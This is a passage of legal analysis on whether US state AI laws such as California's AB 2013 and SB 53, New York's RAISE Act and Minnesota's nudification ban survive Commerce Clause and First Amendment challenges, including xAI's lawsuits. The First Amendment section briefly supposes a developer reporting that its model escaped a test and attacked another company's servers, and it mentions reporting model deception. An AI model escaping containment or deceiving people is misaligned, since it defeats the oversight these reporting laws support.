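California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. It has no size threshold, so it applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as to OpenAI. Trahan's office cited this breadth as a reason to displace the law. The summaries may help an author find out whether a company used her books, but they contain little information about catastrophic risk.

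| Federal proposal | Would AB 2013 survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No | It regulates AI models |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No, for three years, according to its sponsor | It specifically regulates model development |
| Original FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably | It isn't about catastrophic risk, audits or incidents |
| The three proposals of December 2026 | Yes | They set a minimum and leave stronger state law in force |

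The moratorium's exemption for general laws would not have saved AB 2013, because AB 2013 singles out AI. California would have had a better argument under the June draft, which preserved state laws on the "offering" of AI products. AB 2013's duty arises when a developer makes a system available to Californians. Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the laws the draft would displace, but a judge would have to apply the text of the statute, which does not include a sponsor's questions and answers. If Congress wants to displace AB 2013, it would do better to say so in the text.

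## Does the Commerce Clause stop states from regulating frontier models?

The Commerce Clause probably doesn't stop states from regulating frontier models if their laws stay close to California's SB 53. No court appears to have ruled on a frontier-model statute as of early December 2026, so the answer has to be inferred from cases about other products, especially pork.

The Supreme Court has long read Congress's power over interstate commerce as also limiting the states. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, judges can strike down some state laws that burden interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject.

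### The three tests

Courts have used three tests to decide whether a state law violates the Commerce Clause. Under the discrimination test, a state may not favour its own businesses over out-of-state competitors. If California required safety frameworks only from out-of-state developers, the law would almost certainly fail this test.

Under the extraterritoriality test, a state may not control business that takes place wholly outside it. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that limited what beer suppliers could charge in neighbouring states. The law made suppliers promise that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in those states.

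The remaining test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), applies to laws that treat everyone alike. Such a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The company in the case grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them just over the border in California. Arizona ordered it to pack them in the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The Court held that improving the reputation of Arizona's growers did not justify making the company build a $200,000 packing plant.

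### What the justices decided about pork

The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Two farming organisations sued, and the lower courts dismissed the case before anyone had presented evidence. The Supreme Court therefore had to decide only whether the organisations' allegations, if true, could amount to a violation of the Commerce Clause.

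The farmers conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian and out-of-state producers alike, so they relied on the other two tests. All nine justices rejected their extraterritoriality argument that a state law is invalid simply because it has large practical effects elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that *Healy* and similar cases were about states protecting local businesses, and that nearly every state law has effects outside the state. He added that courts must still sometimes decide where one state's authority ends and another's begins.

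The justices split over *Pike*.

| Justices | Can courts weigh this burden against these benefits? | Did the farmers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | For California |
| Barrett | No | Yes | For California |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | For California |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back |

California won five to four, but no reason for rejecting the *Pike* claim had a majority. Six justices thought courts could weigh the law's burdens against its benefits, and five thought the farmers had alleged a substantial burden.

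Those who thought courts could not weigh animal welfare against farmers' costs argued that the two have no common measure. Justice Antonin Scalia had made the same complaint in 1988, comparing the task to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

The four justices who found no substantial burden said farmers could give all their pigs more space, keep separate pigs for California, or stop selling there. They relied on *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), which held that the Commerce Clause does not protect a company's preferred "methods of operation". Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed, citing the farmers' own figures, which put the extra cost at $13 a pig, or 9.2 per cent, and at least $290 million for the industry. He also worried that the rule would reach farmers who did not want to sell in California.

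When no opinion has a majority, lower courts normally follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result. Goldsmith and Volokh conclude in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the opinion about farmers' choices has the narrowest reasoning. Under that opinion, *Pike* claims are hard to win, but courts can still apply the *Pike* test.

Both sides of the AI debate sometimes misdescribe the split. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memorandum for the industry group American Innovators Network, treats the four-justice passage as the opinion of the Court, which makes its client's position look weaker than it is. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture-capital firm a16z, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make the opposite error by writing that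 the four dissenters would have invalidated Proposition 12. The dissenters would only have sent the case back, as the Federalist Society's summary explains.

### Does SB 53 favour Californian firms?

SB 53 applies the same duties to developers wherever they are based. Most leading developers are based in California, so much of the cost of complying falls on the state's own industry.

A challenger could argue that established companies wanted SB 53 as a way to hold back rivals from other states. Perault and Ramaswamy raise this possibility about state AI laws in general, and Anthropic did support SB 53. But the law exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties, so it seems poorly suited to protecting incumbents.

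New York and Illinois are in a different position because most of the companies their laws cover are based elsewhere. Their position is helped by *Exxon*, in which Maryland had banned oil producers from running petrol stations. Maryland had no oil producers, so every company the ban affected was from outside the state. The Court still found no discrimination, because other out-of-state retailers could compete freely.

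### Can a safety framework stay in California?

A company cannot usefully publish a framework for Californians only, because the framework covers work that the company does once for all its users, such as testing a model before release and guarding its weights. A developer that trains its models in Tennessee and tests them in Washington state must follow its framework in both places, and California can fine it if it doesn't.

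In an essay published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that California and New York "should not be dictating national standards" for laboratories outside their borders. Under *Ross*, a law's influence on business elsewhere no longer makes it invalid, which answers part of their objection. The objection is harder to answer where SB 53 imposes duties directly on conduct that may happen outside California. Proposition 12 applied only to pork sold in California. SB 53's report at release has a similar trigger if the company releases the model there, but its reports on internal use can cover a model that nobody in California has ever used.

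In a memorandum, Arnold & Porter gives the example of North Dakota regulating how companies in other states develop AI, on the grounds that North Dakotans have an interest in safe AI. The firm thinks such a law could be vulnerable, especially if the development had little effect in North Dakota. The law might survive if the effects there were significant, but the firm acknowledges that nobody yet knows where courts will draw the line.

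California is better placed than North Dakota to regulate frontier models because several of the leading developers make their safety decisions in California. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a state fuel standard that rates fuels partly by the emissions from making them, even in other states. But in 2015 the same court held that California could not impose a royalty on art sales in other states just because the seller lived in California. A developer's location in the state may therefore not be enough to justify every duty California places on it.

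Illinois's law is more open to challenge. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers Illinois struck down Indiana's rules on how factories in other states made vaping liquid. A company could compare those rules to Illinois's audit, which may involve examining internal controls at an office in San Francisco. The comparison is imperfect because Indiana prescribed details of the factories, while Illinois lets developers choose their precautions. Courts may also read *Legato* narrowly now because it came before *Ross*.

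The problem also arises for companies that never chose to enter a state. A developer in Texas might release a model's weights for anyone to download, and a start-up in Manhattan might build a product on them. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that New York's RAISE Act, as it stood before the 2026 amendments, could make the Texan developer liable even if it had forbidden use of the model in New York. The amended act confines its heavier duties to large frontier developers, which will usually have customers in New York. A smaller developer of a frontier model, with no business there, would have a much better case against the lighter duties that still apply to it.

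### How heavy is the burden?

Frazier and Thierer argue that AI differs from pork because of the cost of separate training runs, a point Frazier also raised before Congress. They say a laboratory can't keep a separate model for each state the way a farmer can keep some pigs for California. They add that a small change in training can alter a model in lasting and unexpected ways.

That argument is a serious one against a law on training methods, but developers can comply with SB 53 without a second model. The law firm Akerman makes a similar point about Illinois's SB 315. It loosely compares the bill to securities law, which requires companies to disclose risks but doesn't let officials decide which investments are good.

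Compliance costs are also modest for a large developer. Suppose compliance took 25 full-time staff at $400,000 each, or $10 million a year. That would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.1 per cent for one with revenue of $10 billion. The farmers in *Ross* lost despite alleging that their production costs would rise by 9.2 per cent. SB 53 probably adds less than this example suggests, because the major developers published safety frameworks before it passed.

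Arnold & Porter suggest that companies now need more than compliance costs to win under *Pike*. A company would have a stronger case if it couldn't avoid the law by leaving the state, couldn't separate its products by state, or couldn't pass on the cost. A large developer can't separate its safety testing by state, but it can normally recover the cost through subscriptions or other products, and that cost would not fall especially hard on customers outside California. The memorandum leaves open what would happen to a free, open-source model whose developer couldn't recover its costs.

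A state can't defend every burden by calling it a safety measure. Frazier and Thierer cite *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double-trailer trucks after evidence at trial suggested they were as safe as the trucks Iowa allowed. A challenger to SB 53 could similarly demand proof that publishing a framework makes a catastrophe less likely, and California would struggle to provide it. But California would have a much smaller burden to justify. Iowa's ban forced trucks to drive around the state or change trailers at the border, while SB 53 doesn't keep any model out of California.

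Contradictory laws would be worse than duplicated ones. Illinois once required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver had to change them when travelling between the two states. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). The AI equivalent would be if one state required models to refuse detailed questions about viruses and another forbade them to refuse, but the frontier laws don't conflict in this way.

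### A chatbot rule for one state's users

A rule on chatbot behaviour can be much easier to confine to one state. Suppose a state requires a companion app to remind teenagers every three hours to take a break. The company can use internet addresses, phone locations or billing details to estimate where users are, and switch on the reminder only for teenagers in that state.

Courts once assumed that websites could not tell which state a visitor was in. On that basis, a federal judge in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997) struck down a New York law on online material harmful to minors. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the assumption is out of date. It cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law for pornography sites and stressed how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. *Paxton* was a free-speech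 case, so it doesn't settle the Commerce Clause question. Goldsmith and Volokh cite a more relevant Ninth Circuit decision from 2014, in which the court rejected a Commerce Clause challenge to applying California's disability law to CNN's online videos because CNN could offer captions to visitors in California alone.

Location data is sometimes wrong, and some users hide where they are. Goldsmith and Volokh therefore limit their argument to laws that protect companies that make reasonable efforts to identify a state's users. A chatbot law that punished every mistake about a user's location would be harder to defend.

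The Harvard essay applies its argument about tailoring too broadly, to state AI laws in general. A company can give Californian teenagers different reminders, but it can't give Californians a separately tested frontier model at a reasonable price. SB 53 is probably still valid, because developers can comply without changing what they sell elsewhere. Neither argument would support a law on training methods, because a developer that couldn't afford to train a separate model for one state would have to change the model it sells everywhere.

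| | Break reminders for teenagers in one state | SB 53 | A state rule on how to train models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it favour local firms? | No | No | No, if it applies to everyone |
| Can a company limit compliance to that state? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the product change elsewhere? | No | No | Yes |
| Likely result under the Commerce Clause | Valid | Probably valid | Open to serious challenge |

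State licensing of frontier models would also be open to challenge. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block takeover bids made to shareholders across the country. A state official who could stop a model's release nationwide would have similar power. A state would have a better chance of defending a licensing law that blocked the model only within its own borders.

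David Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* (Arizona Law Review, 2025) makes the fullest scholarly case for the states. He argues that *Ross* removed a potentially formidable obstacle to state AI law, and that companies often turn to the dormant Commerce Clause after failing to persuade Congress. He thinks judges can weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules, "but not well", and should leave this to legislators. His argument is convincing for disclosure laws and chatbot rules, but he is too quick to treat *Ross* as settling the extraterritoriality question. The pork law in that case depended on a sale inside California, and some duties on frontier developers don't.

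### Foreign affairs and national security

The Justice Department memorandum that set up the AI Litigation Task Force cites the president's policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". A challenger might build on that policy to argue that frontier models are central to the rivalry with China, and that states have no right to interfere with foreign policy or defence.

Courts have struck down state laws for intruding on foreign affairs, including laws that did not mention diplomacy. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), Oregon's inheritance law had led state judges to pass judgment on communist governments. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Massachusetts had penalised companies for doing business with Burma when Congress had its own sanctions in place.

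*Garamendi*, the 2003 case on presidential agreements about Holocaust claims, looks closest to SB 53 because the preempted law was also a California disclosure law. It required insurers to publish details of policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The Ninth Circuit went further in 2012, striking down a California law on the insurance claims of Armenian genocide victims even though it conflicted with no presidential agreement.

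All these laws dealt with foreign governments or with wrongs committed abroad. SB 53 applies to developers from any country and covers product safety, which states have long regulated. It may slightly affect competition with China, but so do state taxes and building rules for data centres. The law also lets developers redact information to protect national security. *Garamendi* would seriously threaten a state AI law that obstructed an AI agreement the United States had signed with another country, but a general presidential policy of AI dominance isn't such an agreement.

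### Why the question is still open

The Justice Department wants its task force to use the Commerce Clause, but its first intervention against a state AI law (reported in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026) relied on equal protection. xAI had made a Commerce Clause claim in that case, but Colorado replaced the law before the court ruled on that claim.

xAI's other suits don't help much. It challenged California's law on training-data summaries as a violation of its trade secrets and freedom of speech, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Its case against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools rests only on the First Amendment, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records. Neither case concerns a frontier-model statute. The best test of SB 53 under the Commerce Clause would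 be a suit by a large developer that does its training and safety work outside California.

Congress could settle the matter itself by authorising state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, as it did for state insurance regulation in 1945. The Supreme Court requires Congress to make that intention unmistakably clear, and a clause stating only that a federal act does not preempt state law may not be enough. To protect stronger state rules from Commerce Clause challenges too, the sponsors of the three federal proposals of December 2026 would need to write that Congress authorises states to regulate frontier developers even when the work takes place in another state.

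## Does free speech law limit what states can demand of AI developers?

The First Amendment threatens state AI laws more than the Commerce Clause does. The frontier laws mostly require companies to publish or report information, and courts treat that as compelled speech, which the Constitution restricts as it does censorship. Laws on what a chatbot says or what an image tool produces may also restrict speech. No court appears to have ruled on SB 53 or its counterparts under the First Amendment, but Elon Musk's xAI has taken two other state AI laws to federal appeals courts, and one of those courts has put one of them on hold.

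### Three levels of review

A judge hearing a free-speech challenge first decides how closely to examine the law. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three levels of review for laws that make companies disclose information.

| Level of review | Where courts use it | What the law must satisfy | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate or restrict speech because of its content | Narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law falls |
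| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | Directly advances a substantial interest, and goes no further than necessary | Could go either way |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | Reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | The law stands |

Commercial speech is, roughly, speech that proposes a sale or helps people decide on one. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on an electricity company promoting the use of electricity, partly because the ban also covered adverts for efficient appliances. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they would owe court costs. The Court held that the state could require him to disclose this.

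Suppose a state makes chatbot companies reveal whether they train models on users' conversations. Under *Zauderer*, the state need only show that this is a reasonable way to inform customers. Under *Central Hudson*, a company can argue that a narrower disclosure would have been enough. Under strict scrutiny, it can argue that the state could have informed the public itself, and few disclosure laws survive that argument.

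Courts disagree about which disclosures are commercial speech and which of those qualify for *Zauderer*. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in pregnancy centres opposed to abortion, because abortion is a controversial topic. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that courts have since applied this reasoning beyond political controversies. They have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagree about the risk. The same reasoning could threaten states' frontier laws, since scientists also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI.

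### The ruling on social-media reports

In 2022 California passed AB 587, which required social-media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to report to the attorney general twice a year. Each company had to report whether its terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and provide any definitions. It also had to count the posts it had flagged and removed in each category. A company that left something out risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in September 2023.

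A district judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. He reasoned that companies only had to describe policies they already had, and that a description doesn't become controversial just because its subject is. Judge Milan Smith (2024), writing for a Ninth Circuit panel in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, reached the opposite result on the same reports because the panel used a different test. It held that the category reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny, and found that this part of the law would probably fail.

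The panel suggested that California could have asked whether a company moderated certain kinds of speech without making it define them. In his blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, law professor Eric Goldman objects that the panel admitted this alternative might also be unconstitutional. The opinion gives state legislators less guidance on what they can require than on what they should avoid.

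The ruling is narrow. X's appeal did not challenge its duty to post its terms of service, and the panel left open whether California could require companies to describe how they enforce those terms if the law didn't mention particular kinds of content.

### What AB 2013 requires and why xAI sued

AB 2013, California's law on training data, contains no list of political topics. Before releasing a generative AI system to Californians, a developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including:

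- where the data came from or who owns it, and whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- roughly how many data points it contains, and of what types;
- whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information;
- when the developer collected it and first used it;
- whether the developer cleaned or processed it, and why;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated.

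The duty covers releases since January 2022, including free ones. The act contains no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the disclosures from OpenAI and from xAI itself as lists of broad sources. OpenAI lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

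xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the act took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called the act a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company made three claims: that California was taking its property without paying for it, that the act compelled speech, and that its terms were too vague to follow.

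The property claim relies on the Fifth Amendment. Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, sums up the dispute as whether the summary is more like the formula for Coca-Cola or the ingredients label on a cereal box. But even ingredients can be protected. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list each brand's ingredients, because publication would have destroyed valuable secrets. Descriptions as general as "public material" and "data from partners", however, would hardly help a rival build Grok. Sokhansanj argues that xAI's claim becomes much weaker if the state accepts disclosures as general as OpenAI's.

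### Why the district court refused to block AB 2013

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning on speech. He found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the training-data summaries it requires help people choose between AI models. For instance, someone who wants medical answers may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

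xAI had argued that California was really trying to expose biased data and push models towards its own political views. Judge Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from any legislator or from the statute. He also found nothing in the act that regulates a model's output.

The judge was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* requires. But he applied *Central Hudson*, the other test for commercial speech, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. Evidence might later show that such summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California demanded more than it needed.

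The other claims failed at this stage too. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough. The judge responded to the vagueness claim by noting that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

Under *Central Hudson*, California faces a trade-off. If a very general summary satisfies the act, the burden on xAI is small and its secrets are safe, but the state will struggle to show that the summary directly helps consumers. If the act requires enough detail to be useful, xAI's trade-secret claim is stronger. California would largely avoid this problem under *Zauderer*, because it would need to show only a reasonable link between the summary and the state's purpose.

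### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. The district court has paused the case in the meantime, and AB 2013 remains in force.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. In its opening brief it called the district court's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) records. At the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends. The question exposes a weakness in the state's case, since nearly any fact about a company might interest some customer.

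Some groups that usually side with speakers against governments support California. One is the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should review less strictly laws that require companies to give people accurate information about commercial products. This position makes sense if free speech is partly for the benefit of listeners, who learn more when companies disclose more.

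Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' fears that a broad ruling for xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) in the training-data appeal would endanger the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, whose legal group filed a brief against xAI, nevertheless expects the courts to favour California. The judges could also easily avoid a broad ruling by agreeing that xAI hasn't yet shown it is likely to win and sending the case back for evidence. A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois.

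### Facts, judgements and private reports

SB 53 falls between AB 2013 and the social-media law. It requires some factual information, such as a model's release date and intended uses. It also requires judgements, above all in the summaries of how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. Courts treat that difference as important. In 2006 a federal appeals court struck down an Illinois rule that required an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because whether a game is sexually explicit is a matter of opinion.

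A safety framework mixes the two. It describes the company's own policies, and anyone can check whether the company follows them. The district judge in the X case said much the same about content-moderation policies, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed. A developer could also argue that SB 53 imposes the state's view of a disputed subject, since a company that considers loss of control unrealistic must still explain how it would manage that risk.

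California has a good answer. SB 53 lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable and say that it considers a risk remote. It also concerns the safety of the company's own product, whereas the social-media law made platforms take positions on other people's opinions. Americans argue about whether racist speech and disinformation should be allowed, but how a company tests whether its model will help with nerve agents is much closer to an engineering question.

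A safety framework is harder to show to be commercial speech than a training-data summary. Judge Bernal reasoned that training-data summaries help customers choose a product. Few people choose a chatbot based on its biological-weapons tests, and frontier laws mainly protect people who may never use the model. In 2001 the federal appeals court that covers New York applied *Zauderer* to a Vermont rule requiring labels on lamps that contain mercury, even though the rule's aim was to keep mercury out of the environment. New York could rely on that case to defend the RAISE Act. California would have to persuade the Ninth Circuit, which has recently taken a narrower view of commercial speech.

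Letting companies report confidentially, as SB 53 does with risks from internal use, helps with trade secrets but doesn't remove the free-speech issue. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked another California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. Although those reports were also confidential, the court applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to "opine on" children's exposure to harmful content. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court also stopped California from collecting the names of charities' major donors, although the state had promised to keep them confidential.

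Those precedents concern opinions about content and the freedom to join a group, which are little like an AI developer telling the state that its model escaped from a test and attacked another company's servers. Carmakers must report defects and drug companies must report side effects, and courts seldom treat these duties as a free-speech problem. The duty to report deception by a model is the one part of incident reporting that is more open to a free-speech challenge, because it depends on the company's own judgement of catastrophic risk.

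Illinois's audit duty raises a different problem because it requires large developers to publish an outsider's report on them. A company could argue that the state is making it publish criticism of itself. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington accepted a similar argument from manufacturers against a federal rule that required them to say their products had not been found free of minerals that fund war in central Africa. Illinois can reply that its auditors, much like financial auditors, check compliance with published commitments rather than pass moral judgement.

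### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Laws on chatbots also raise the question of whether the words a model produces are anyone's speech. The best-known ruling on this comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, died by suicide. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence and defective product design.

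The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. It cited earlier cases in which families blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, Courthouse News reported. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to a news report republished by Middle Tennessee State University.

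The judge in Garcia left open, at an early stage of the case, whether chatbots have free-speech protection, though people often cite her decision as a ruling that they have none. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed it. The free-speech group FIRE complains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory.

Part of the explanation may be how the company argued. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) notes that it relied on its users' right to receive content instead of its own right to publish. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology make the other argument in a brief, saying that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of the people who build and use it. That is convincing when a company trains a model to write in a certain style or favour a certain view, but less so for an answer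 that nobody at the company intended or expected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised but did not resolve a similar doubt about platforms that leave content decisions to AI.

*The Listener's First Amendment* argues that courts need not decide whether software can speak, because its audience is human. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, people in the state would lose access to political criticism, and a court should strike down the ban for that reason. The article concedes that this reasoning could endanger the regulation of any product that produces words, so courts will need to limit it.

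One sensible way to set the limit is to ask what the listener loses. A teenager who mentions suicide and sees a hotline number loses nothing. A notice that an AI companion isn't human is also short, factual and hard to dispute, so it should pass under *Zauderer*. Oregon's ban on simulating romance with minors is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it removes content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, holding that the state had no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. Oregon could answer that it is regulating a product that, unlike any video game in 2011, adapts itself to keep a particular child attached.

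The chatbot's status hardly matters when a person uses AI to make something and publishes it. Christopher Kohls made a parody video of Kamala Harris with AI, and courts treated it as his own speech when he sued California over its election-deepfake laws. The state argued that the deepfakes it had banned were harmful lies that the First Amendment doesn't protect, but a federal judge struck down one law and blocked another, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports.

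### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota's ban can also cover general image generators. xAI, which offers one called Grok Imagine, therefore sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. The company argues that the law restricts speech based on its content and is overbroad, meaning it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech along with what the state may ban.

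The US Justice Department supported xAI, arguing that Minnesota went much further than federal law and could stifle AI technology (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). A state law isn't invalid just because it goes further than federal law, but under strict scrutiny xAI could cite the narrower federal rules as evidence that Minnesota had a less restrictive option. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and FIRE also thought some of the law's language went too far. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), by a critic of both Musk and nudification apps, faults the law for not being narrowly tailored.

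Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July. The company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law to ask for one, and he wrote that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction on similar grounds, finding that xAI had shown no irreparable harm and that the balance of harms favoured the state "steeply". He cited a study of a social-media site's AI editing tool, which had produced about 3 million realistic sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children.

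Judge Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and said he would consider that later. This was unusual for a speech case. Courts normally treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm, so the result tends to depend on whether the challenger is likely to win. By relying on delay, he left his order open to challenge on appeal.

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, blocked enforcement while the appeal continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges usually consider the likely winner before granting such an order, so it is a bad sign for Minnesota,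 but it isn't a ruling on the law's validity. The appeal itself appeared to be undecided in early December.

Minnesota can defend its aim fairly easily. In 2020 the state's supreme court applied strict scrutiny to a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, and upheld it. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit did the same for a conviction over a fake sexual image that used a real child's face. These rulings show that a restriction can survive strict scrutiny when the victim is a real, identifiable person.

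The law's liability rule is harder to defend. xAI says Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against such images and has sued users it accuses of evading them. Yet a single image that gets past those protections could cost a supplier up to $500,000. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a city could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without proof that he knew its contents, because booksellers would then stop selling lawful books too. An image company facing that penalty might likewise refuse to edit any photograph of a person in a swimsuit. Minnesota could reduce the problem by exempting suppliers that take reasonable precautions.

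### Which duties are most exposed

| Duty | Example | Likely level of review | Risk of losing in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't deceive customers | Consumer-protection law | None for fraud | Very low |
| Act safely or fairly | Whistleblower protection, following a framework | Usually none under the First Amendment | Very low |
| Report facts about accidents to the state | Incident reports | Lenient, if any | Low |
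| Say that a chatbot isn't human | New York's companion law | *Zauderer* | Low |
| Publish facts about a product | AB 2013 | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* | Low to moderate |
| Publish a safety framework | SB 53 | Disputed | Moderate |
| State how dangerous a model is | Risk summaries in the frontier laws | Disputed, possibly strict | Moderate to high |
| Don't produce certain content | Oregon's romance rule, Minnesota's ban | Often strict | High, unless narrowly written |

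A state can make a frontier law less vulnerable to a free speech challenge by asking developers for evidence rather than opinions. A developer could report which tests it ran, what the model did in them and which safeguards it then added. Readers could judge the danger for themselves, and the developer would not have to endorse the state's view of it. But raw test results mean little to most people, and the developer's own judgement is often the most useful information it can give them.

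## Do state AI laws change what companies do?

State AI laws have changed what some companies publish, and at least one has led a company to withdraw a product from a state. It is much harder to tell whether they have made AI safer, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and much of what developers send California under it is confidential. The fullest evidence on how a disclosure law works comes from New York City's 2023 rule on hiring software. Researchers found published audits for about one in twenty employers covered by their study.

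### What would count as success

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. By that standard, the law succeeds if officials learn important facts that developers would otherwise have kept private.

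To reduce risk, the developer also has to report accurately, somebody has to spot a weakness in the report, and the developer has to fix it. A published framework is weak evidence that any of this has happened, because a company can neglect an excellent framework or take much more care than a vague one suggests.

Counting catastrophes won't answer the question either. Suppose SB 53 cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of a decade without one would rise only from about 90 per cent to 95 per cent, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the law had worked. Better evidence would be a developer delaying a release because of a test it had to disclose, or outside evaluators finding that its safeguards were improving.

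### What SB 53 has added

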